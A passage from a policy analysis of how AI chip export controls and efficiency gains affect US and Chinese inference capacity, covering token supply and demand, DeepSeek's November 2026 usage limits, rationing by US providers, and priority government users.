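In every row, the small fleet answers 600 million queries a day, three times as many as before. Its users are better off even when ε is 1.5 and the share of queries it can answer has fallen. But the large fleet can answer all 5.2 billion queries in that case, so the gap between them has grown from 800 million answers a day to 4.6 billion. Greater efficiency can help a country under compute denial and still increase the number of answers it loses because of denial.

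The evidence about ε for AI is mostly indirect. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, written in the weeks after R1's release, reports that American cloud companies expected the model to increase demand for inference. Their supporters cited the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource in total once they can use it more efficiently. The experience of DeepSeek's own app seemed to support this. It topped app store charts outside China in late January 2025, then quickly lost momentum because DeepSeek lacked the computing power for all the new users, even though R1 was among the cheapest reasoning models in the world to run. The pressure eased partly because American cloud providers and app developers began to host the model themselves.

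The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) described a similar surge among companies in June, when finance departments were getting unexpectedly large bills for AI coding. Uber had already spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding. But Uber would have set that budget in late 2025, before coding agents worked well, so the overspending reflects better tools at least as much as cheaper ones. The same is true of the demand for R1, which gave many people their first look at a written reasoning trace. When AI improves, demand rises at every price, so that growth is weak evidence about ε. A provider with too few chips is equally short whether better tools or lower prices raise demand, but growth that comes from new abilities could slow even while prices keep falling.

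### World supply and demand for tokens

In its May 2026 study, Epoch AI compared the growth of supply and demand. It estimated that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce, for a fixed model and context length, grows about 3.4-fold a year. This matches the growth in the chips' total arithmetic speed, which limits token production in the long run because it is growing more slowly than their total memory bandwidth, which grows 4.1-fold a year.

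Epoch estimated demand from two counts of tokens processed, both growing about tenfold a year. Google's services were processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, including those for search summaries. The research firm Exponential View put the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. If the trends in supply and demand continued, the ratio of demand to supply would almost triple every year.

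Epoch calls these counts imperfect. They do not separate large models from small ones or long contexts from short ones, and many prices changed during the period. A more basic problem is that both counts cover only tokens that providers served. Providers cannot serve more tokens than their chips can handle, so the tenfold growth was possible only because they used idle chips, moved traffic to smaller models or found other savings. Epoch suggests that smaller, more efficient models made the growth possible. This roughly fits the numbers, since 3.4-fold growth in capacity multiplied by a threefold gain in efficiency is about tenfold, although Gundlach and colleagues measured compute per benchmark result, not per token. On this reading, the tenfold figure is evidence that efficiency has so far kept up with demand, but it does not measure how much demand went unmet.

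Other evidence does point to a shortage, mainly for agents. Anthropic reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours. Epoch found that at the end of 2025 the Nvidia chips it studied could have served all the world's tokens with a trillion-parameter model if requests were short or of medium length. For long agent sessions, the chips could serve at most 500 million tokens a second. Epoch estimates that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple do, those engineers alone would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

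Figures from autumn 2026 change the supply estimate in both directions. The 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity that Li measured would narrow the gap, with tenfold growth in demand outpacing supply by a factor of about two each year. But Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that pace, the total stock will eventually grow at about the same rate, and any faster growth in agent capacity will have to come from chips better suited to inference or from better software.

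These figures are for the whole world. Since 2022, 72% of global AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Much of the growth in agent capacity comes from Nvidia's newest racks, which Chinese companies can't import. China's capacity has therefore probably grown less than 4.6-fold, but there is no similar reason for Chinese demand to grow more slowly than demand elsewhere.

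### When the savings go to harder tasks

Within days of R1's release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that efficiency made the controls more important. In his example, a model that costs $10 million to train solves 40% of a set of coding tasks, and one that costs $100 million solves 60%. A method that doubles efficiency would cut those costs to $5 million and $50 million. Amodei expects companies to reinvest the savings, because a more capable model is worth so much to them that the gains "end up entirely devoted to training smarter models". He guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, and noted that spending on training was still rising.

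Amodei was writing about training, and his argument is weaker for inference. A company trains a model once and every user benefits from the improvement, whereas somebody has to pay for each answer at inference. More compute doesn't help a person whose question already has a complete answer, as with the medical questions in HealthBench. Amodei's argument does fit agents and research, where a saving on one task lets the user attempt a longer one.

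Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running benchmarks has risen, which is some evidence that developers have put their savings into more capable models. It is weaker evidence about what users choose, because people who run benchmarks test the most expensive models whether or not many customers use them.

Amodei's company also competes with DeepSeek. Rhodium Group points out that developers of closed models have a business interest in keeping Chinese challengers short of chips, even if their national security arguments are sincere. That interest is a reason to want spending data before accepting the word "entirely", though it does not make the argument wrong.

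If the savings do go to harder tasks, a shortage persists but affects different work. Everyone comes to have enough compute for the tasks models were used for in 2025, but a country with few chips still lacks enough for the newest and longest agent tasks. A study that held the task fixed would therefore find the shortage disappearing, while one that compared the country with the leader each year might find no improvement.

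### Methods that both sides can use

Heim and Huang's distinction between an access effect and a performance effect comes from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), which models training costs. In that model, hardware determines how much computation a given sum buys, and algorithms determine how much performance that computation produces. If everyone has access to an improvement in either, small investors gradually reach abilities that only the largest once had, but the largest investor still reaches each new ability first.

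When two countries share an improvement in inference, the ratio between their chip fleets stays the same, as it does when traces get longer. But what their users receive can still become more equal. Pilz and colleagues describe performance ceilings on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits, where programs have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Once the leader is near the ceiling, a better method barely improves the leader's results and lets the others catch up.

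Companies also don't share all their methods. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to benefit more than others, because they can hire the best researchers, keep discoveries to themselves and design their own chips. DeepSeek, by contrast, published R1's weights and much of its method. As long as Chinese developers publish and the leading American ones do not, any one-sided gain in efficiency is more likely to favour the United States. Some gains also depend on new hardware. Pilz and colleagues report that support for less precise number formats improved chips' performance per dollar by up to ten times, and a company with older chips can't get that benefit from software.

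### Somala's 30-fold lead

Somala's calculation that a 30-fold efficiency lead would outweigh a 15-fold hardware deficit is the clearest case for the opposite view, that one-sided efficiency could favour China. But the lead comes from the 27-fold price gap between R1 and o1, and a price includes profit. Rhodium Group cites estimates that OpenAI earned a margin of 50 to 75% on the models it sold to software developers. If DeepSeek sold R1 at cost, the gap in cost was then between 6.75 and 13.5 times. Both are less than 15, so China would have had less inference than the United States, not more. (If DeepSeek made a profit, the gap in cost was larger than this, and if it sold at a loss, smaller.)

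The lead also has to last, and several American companies were running R1 themselves within weeks. Somala notes that Chinese laboratories could withhold future breakthroughs, but their rivals would still only have to halve a 30-fold lead to bring the two countries level. At the rate Gundlach and colleagues found prices falling, American companies would make a twofold gain in about four or five months. To stay ahead, Chinese companies would have to improve just as fast and keep every improvement secret.

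According to Epoch's figures from May 2026, OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot charged for Kimi K2.6. Epoch guessed that OpenAI had a 50% margin and that Moonshot sold close to cost, which would make GPT-5.5 about 3.75 times as expensive to serve. But Kimi was the weaker model, about as capable as GPT-5 had been the previous August, and it cost about as much as OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Much of this cost gap therefore reflects differences in the models' size and ability rather than greater efficiency at Moonshot. The hardware deficit, by comparison, is about sevenfold if it follows the shares of computing power that have gone to the US and China since 2022.

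| Case | Efficiency lead | Hardware deficit | China's inference, compared with the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somala's figures | 30 | 15 | 2 |
| R1 and o1, if OpenAI's margin was 50% | 13.5 | 15 | 0.9 |
| R1 and o1, if OpenAI's margin was 75% | 6.75 | 15 | 0.45 |
| Both countries run R1 | 1 | 15 | 0.07 |
| Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 | at most 3.75 | 7 | about 0.5 |

The last row excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which would reduce the deficit. It also compares prices per token, although models use different numbers of tokens per answer.

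### Uses with a fixed standard

The sceptics of early 2025 wrote mostly about training. *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that a chip shortage forced Chinese engineers to find efficient methods that American engineers had less reason to look for. The controls might therefore speed up Chinese progress, and once China can also make leading chips, it will have both the chips and the methods. Amodei disputes that scarcity explains DeepSeek's success, because he estimates that its chip count was within a factor of two or three of those of the major American laboratories. Neither Brookings nor Amodei can show what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited chips.

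Rhodium Group takes the more moderate view that better algorithms complement computing power, and it expects leading developers to use them to build larger models. In its view, R1 mattered mainly because it spread cheap open reasoning models around the world.

A stronger objection combines the falling cost with the performance ceilings that Pilz and colleagues describe. For a use with a fixed standard of good enough, and a limited number of queries, every gain in efficiency brings the end of the shortage closer. It makes no difference that the other side has ten times as many chips or uses the same methods, because it has no use for the surplus. Let S be the number of times by which demand exceeds capacity. If efficiency grows by a factor of e each year, the stock of chips by c and the number of queries by q, the shortage ends after

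log(S) / log(e × c / q)

years. With a fivefold shortage, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency and no change in chips or queries, that is the 18 months calculated above. If the number of queries doubles every year, it takes four years. If it triples, the shortage never ends unless the country also gets more chips.

Many uses need only a fixed level of performance. Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, notes that some already work well on a small, old model, perhaps one that runs free on a phone. Pilz and colleagues mention voice control with a fixed set of commands, and filters that detect harmful phrases. Such filters are a problem for defenders of the controls. Heim and Huang expected limited computing power to obstruct mass surveillance, but software that scans messages for forbidden subjects may be good enough for a censor long before it matches the best model. Denying chips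 would delay this use by a few years at most.

Ordinary chat is probably similar. Epoch AI expects everyday users to switch to smaller models if computing power runs short, and to lose little, because small models soon match what the largest models could do shortly before. This would also limit the harm in China, provided companies there can train or download the small models.

Greater efficiency does not end a shortage where success depends on outperforming a rival. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of trading, where a tiny speed advantage can decide who profits, and law, where the aim is to defeat the other side's argument. If a new method halves the time an AI needs to prepare a case, a lawyer gains little from it when the opponent uses the same method to prepare twice as thoroughly. Cybersecurity often works the same way, because a defender has to find a weakness before an attacker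 does.

Cheaper reasoning might ease a shortage of chips for agents that do ordinary office work, depending on how much of that work needs the best models. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. If China got a tenth of that computing power, it could run a few million to a few tens of millions of the best agents, or hundreds of millions of cheaper ones. Hundreds of millions might be more than Chinese employers can find work for, but a few million would be far too few if most of the work needs the best models.

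## Who goes short when serving capacity runs out

A provider with more requests than its chips can handle must turn users away, take chips from training, or give everyone shorter contexts, slower answers, less reasoning or a smaller model. A government can decide which users go without, so a national shortage may not affect the users the chip controls are meant to hinder.

### What a provider can cut

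| Cut | Example of the saving | Effect on delivered capability |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | One query for each query refused | Existing users keep full quality, and newcomers get nothing |
| Queries per user | Over 40% of queries, if a few heavy users send half of them | Most users notice nothing, and heavy users lose most of their access |
| Context length | Eight H100s running Kimi K2.6 have room for 500 users at 8,000 tokens but only 31 at 128,000 | Short questions work as before, but long documents and agent sessions fail |
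| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra writes a third as many tokens at medium effort as at maximum | Its score on the Intelligence Index falls from 57 to 52 |
| Speed | Three times as many users for answers that take a fifth longer | Users get the same answers later |
| Model size | The 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 needs 38% of R1's arithmetic per token | The score on the AIME falls from 80% to 70%, and long tasks probably suffer more |
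| Training | Up to two thirds more serving capacity, if deployment already has 60% of the chips | Users lose nothing at first, but the next model arrives later |

The figure for queries per user comes from a hypothetical case in which 95 million people send five queries a day and another 5 million send 105, a billion in total. A daily cap of 20 queries per user would reduce the total to 575 million, and 95% of users would never reach the cap.

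Slowing down is cheap at first. At 50 tokens a second for each user, the eight H100s spend most of their time reading Kimi's weights and can serve only about 150 people with 8,000 tokens of context each. At 43 tokens a second they can serve 500, the most their memory can hold, and further users have to queue. (These figures use the chips' rated bandwidth.)

Outsiders are less likely to notice a lower default reasoning effort or a switch to a smaller model than a closed sign-up page or a daily quota, because the answers still arrive and look normal. A count of complaints about quotas would therefore miss much of the shortage at a provider that prefers hidden cuts.

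Tencent has openly chosen a smaller model for Xiaowei, the assistant in its messaging app WeChat. About 30 million people use Xiaowei each day. The technology commentator 卫夕指北 (2026), in *小微日活3000万*, quotes the company's president, Martin Lau, as saying that Xiaowei is deliberately weaker than Meta's Muse. Tencent wants to give all 1.4 billion WeChat users an adequate assistant first, and expects to match Muse within 12 to 18 months as its chips produce more tokens. Lau said serving all WeChat users would cost less per quarter than the company's chatbot Yuanbao did early in 2026.

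### DeepSeek's limits of November 2026

On Sunday 15 November 2026, people using DeepSeek's free app and website began to hit new limits. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* describes users who reached a daily quota after less than two hours, which DeepSeek blamed on busy servers. DeepSeek cut the maximum input to about 40,000 characters. It also stopped people from resuming long conversations after seven days without activity, or in some cases after 72 hours. In another notice, quoted by the Chinese business publication Caixin, DeepSeek said that insufficient computing power meant the model could read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens of a long file.

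These limits affect heavy users and long contexts but barely affect someone who asks a few short questions. When somebody returns to a conversation after a week, the provider must either have kept its KV cache all that time or process the whole text again, so closing dormant conversations saves either storage or computation. People who used DeepSeek to revise papers or to carry on role-playing conversations for weeks lost the most.

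The American rule on overseas data centres can't have caused DeepSeek's chat limits, because the Bureau of Industry and Security filed it a day after the limits appeared. Trouble had also been building for some time, with eight incidents since October on the status page for DeepSeek's chat service and its paid service for developers, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026).

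Demand is a more likely trigger. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 59.2 trillion tokens through OpenRouter in the week to 15 November, more than any other model there. That is about 8.5 trillion a day, although the count includes prompts, and other companies may host part of the traffic on their own chips. An industry insider told Yicai Global that DeepSeek may have to trade off training, paid developer services and free chat against one another. Free chat brings in no money, so it is the obvious one to cut.

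DeepSeek may also have had a commercial motive. It sells no subscription to ordinary users, but a developer found fairly complete code for managing quotas in its website, along with a reference to a "coding plan". Some users said they would gladly pay. A company preparing to charge would want to limit its free service even if it had chips to spare. DeepSeek has announced no policy and given no explanation beyond the notices. The older chip controls are a plausible underlying cause, but nobody has demonstrated the link.

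### Rationing in the United States

American companies, which face no chip controls at home, rationed their services in a similar way earlier in the year. On 20 April 2026, GitHub (2026), Microsoft's code-hosting platform, closed three plans of its coding assistant Copilot to new subscribers. It kept the free plan open and tightened usage limits on individual plans. GitHub said agents had changed how much computing power Copilot needed, because long, parallel sessions now regularly used far more than the plans had allowed for.

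GitHub also rationed access by model, restricting Claude Opus 4.7 to the $39-a-month plan and withdrawing the earlier Opus models altogether (Willison, *Changes to GitHub Copilot Individual plans*, 2026). On 17 June, after pausing new sign-ups for about eight weeks, GitHub announced that it would gradually reopen them (*Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening*, 2026).

Anthropic's shortage eased after it rented more chips. In May 2026 the company took over all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI. The same day, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits of its coding agent, Claude Code, and ended the lower peak-hour limits that some subscribers had faced. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the site has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, including H100s, H200s and GB200s.

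Some of the relief was temporary. According to *The Raise That Is a Cut* (paddo, 2026), Claude Code's weekly limit rose from a standard 100 to 150 in May, then settled at 125 from 14 September. Anthropic accurately described the final figure as both a 25% increase over the standard limit and a 17% cut from the May limit.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% by May. It puts the cost of Anthropic's deal, which also covers part of a second data centre, at up to $15 billion a year, more than the company spent on computing in 2025. Anthropic could afford this because its annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter. A Chinese company with the same revenue could not have made the same purchase. Otherwise, the American episode was much like what DeepSeek's users experienced, so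 quotas and busy-server messages are weak evidence of chip denial.

### Telling denial from ordinary scarcity

Comparing chip prices across borders would help distinguish the effect of denial from an ordinary shortage. An ordinary shortage makes the same chip more expensive everywhere, as happened with GPU rental in the first months of 2026, while denial should make it more expensive in China than abroad. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg broadcast, mentions that prices of controlled chips have risen in China but gives no figures. That rise would be evidence of denial only if it exceeded the rise abroad. Higher prices in China than abroad would also be a change from late 2024, when GPUs were reportedly cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

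The length of a shortage is also evidence of its cause. GitHub's closed plans and Anthropic's peak-hour limits lasted weeks or months and eased when the companies found capacity or changed their plans. If DeepSeek has money and customers but still can't lift its limits by the summer of 2027, chip denial becomes a better explanation. Waiting times measured on a fixed set of requests would show a lasting shortage more clearly than quotas do, because a company can change a quota for commercial reasons.

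The most direct evidence is a purchase that a buyer wanted and could afford but had to abandon because of a rule. Several Chinese companies have now abandoned such purchases. The Taiwanese outlet Yam News, citing The Information, reports that Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre. That sum would rent about 8,600 chips for a year at $2 per chip-hour, the rate used in DeepSeek's published training cost, though Blackwell chips probably cost more. Nvidia has also told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Tencent is withdrawing from some computing contracts it had prepaid.

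No report describes a blocked purchase by DeepSeek. Any such evidence would also have to distinguish the effect of American rules from that of Chinese rules, because many H200s have been waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval.

Tencent's position is some evidence against a general shortage. In the week when DeepSeek imposed its limits, Tencent told investors that its revenue from renting out GPUs had grown by more than 30% in a quarter. Its workplace agent WorkBuddy uses over 100 trillion tokens a day and has more than 10 million daily users, according to 卫夕指北. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* reports that Lau thinks Chinese chips can fully support inference, and that his colleague James Mitchell said they already run economical models such as Hy4 Flash efficiently. Executives have reason to reassure investors, but Tencent would be unlikely to rent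 out GPUs if it were desperately short of serving capacity.

DeepSeek may not have rented any of that capacity because the price was too high for a free service, or because it needed chips that Tencent wasn't offering. If price was the reason, free users went short because of a business decision, although chip denial could still have raised the price. Other Chinese companies expect shortages. Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its previous pace in 2028.

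### Priority users

Even a severe national shortage would not necessarily affect every user. A military planner, an intelligence analyst or a weapons researcher may need few queries, and a government can give them priority. CSIS made a similar objection about training, arguing that China's total computing power mattered less than whether it could concentrate enough for one laboratory to match the American leaders. CSIS expected the advantage of concentrating chips to run out because training one leading model might require millions of them by 2030, but serving a small group of users has no comparable minimum.

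China has already tried to pool computing power for national use. Its National Unified Computing Power Network, launched in 2022, was meant to work somewhat like an electricity grid and provide 300 exaflops (300 × 10¹⁸ operations a second) by 2025. CSIS calculates that this is equivalent to 75,000 H100s.

Suppose a Chinese ministry runs 10,000 agents day and night, each writing 50 tokens a second. That is 4.3 million tokens a day per agent, about four times Epoch AI's estimate for a Meta employee and enough for 240 of the 60-step sessions described earlier. The agents' share of the small fleet's 2 trillion tokens a day depends on how much input the chips have to process.

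| Tokens counted | Daily total for 10,000 agents | Share of the small fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 43 billion | 2% |
| Output and new input, with caching | 166 billion | 8% |
| Output and all input, without caching | 5.7 trillion | nearly three times the whole fleet |

With caching, the agents take 8% of the fleet, or more if memory is the limit. Their sessions average about 40,000 tokens of context, so each KV cache takes five times as much memory as that of a user with 8,000 tokens. If each token an agent writes therefore uses five times the usual capacity, the agents' share rises to about 17%.

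WorkBuddy, a real Chinese product, handles 100 trillion tokens a day. If that total includes cached input, as such totals often do, the ministry's 5.7 trillion would be about 6% of WorkBuddy's load.

Now suppose stricter controls reduce the fleet's output from 2 trillion tokens a day to 1.2 trillion, roughly the difference between Rhodium Group's two policies for 2027. If priority users take a share *a* of the original fleet and the fleet shrinks by a fraction *x*, everyone else loses

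x / (1 − a)

of what they had. With *a* at 8% and *x* at 40%, the public loses about 44% and the ministry loses nothing. The public would have to lose everything before the ministry lost a single agent.

Defenders of the controls can reply that serious work won't stop at 10,000 agents. At the same rate of use, about 120,000 agents would fill the small fleet, and OpenAI's researchers were recently doubling the value of their agent use every month. A ministry that started at 8% of capacity and doubled its use monthly would fill the fleet in less than four months. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, each 60-step session costs about $1.60, so 10,000 agents would also cost $1.4 billion a year. A large military could afford this, but it would expect results for the money.

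Many priority jobs need far less capacity, though. Each attempt at The Last Ones, the British institute's simulated attack on a company network, used up to 100 million tokens. At that rate, ten attempts against each of 1,000 networks would take up to a trillion tokens, or half of the small fleet's daily output. Spread over a month, they would take less than 2% of its output. The attacker would run short of capacity only if all the attacks had to happen at once, or if success on real networks took many more attempts.

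The reply is stronger for work that grows with the size of a population. An intelligence service using a model to read a billion messages a day at 500 tokens each would need a quarter of the small fleet. If the model spent 10,000 tokens reasoning about each message, the service would need five fleets of that size. It could use a small filter for most messages and reserve long reasoning for the suspicious ones, as commercial providers do when they route queries. AI research can also use almost any number of agents. If that research is the government's priority, the government can't protect it from the shortage, because the research itself fills the fleet.

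A company that gives the state priority on a tenth of its chips earns less, unless the state pays what other customers would have paid. The lost income could be large, since some Tencent users already spend up to 40,000 yuan (about $6,000) a month on tokens.

### Training and serving on the same chips

Reinforcement learning makes a developer one of the largest users of its own serving capacity, because the model generates practice attempts the same way it generates answers for customers. A chip generating these attempts can't serve the public at the same time.

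Leading companies don't publish how many tokens they generate in training, so any estimate has to start from the 5.3 million responses in R1-Zero's training. Training an agent takes more tokens because each attempt is a whole session. 5.3 million attempts would take about 370 billion tokens if each were a 60-step session with caching, or 5.3 trillion if each used a million tokens.

If a company had a tenth of the small fleet, the first of these runs would occupy all its chips for almost two days and the second for 27 days. Developers also repeat runs and abandon some of them. Ten runs a year would use about 5% of the company's capacity in the first case and 73% in the second. Most companies probably wouldn't accept 73%, since by Heim and Huang's figures only 20 to 40% of computing power is left for all training and research. Generating attempts therefore plausibly takes between 5 and 40%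 of a company's chips. Even the lower end is comparable to what the ministry's 10,000 agents would use.

The competition is less severe than this share suggests, because AI use varies through the day. A company can generate training attempts at night on chips that serve users in the afternoon, if its training software can tolerate interruptions. It can also generate them on chips with slow arithmetic and fast memory, and keep its best chips for updating the weights.

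Tencent can serve a finished model on Chinese chips, but training its successor depends more on advanced chips abroad. This may explain why the company expects the new American rule to delay its models but not its services. Lau told investors that the rule would affect training and that the next version of Hunyuan, Tencent's main model, might take longer. Tencent had been releasing a major version about every two months, most recently Hy4 on 4 November.

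The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot also concern new models, but the stated causes differ. Yam News, citing Reuters, reports that Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter blamed part of the delay on increasingly effective measures against distillation. The limits on overseas computing could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It is built on an existing model with about 750 billion parameters.

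Moonshot's main stated problem is chips. The company rents its computing power, preferably abroad. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, but people familiar with its plans think the next one, Kimi K4, could slip to the middle of 2027 because computing power inside China can't fill the gap. Moonshot has reportedly rented more capacity in Europe and plans to discuss training on Chinese chips. It has also begun to distil models from Google and Meta because it finds Anthropic's and OpenAI's harder to use. Neither company answered Reuters' questions.

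Z.AI has already missed a date, whereas Moonshot's delay has only been forecast. If the forecast is right, Kimi's users will wait longer for a better model even if Moonshot never imposes a quota.
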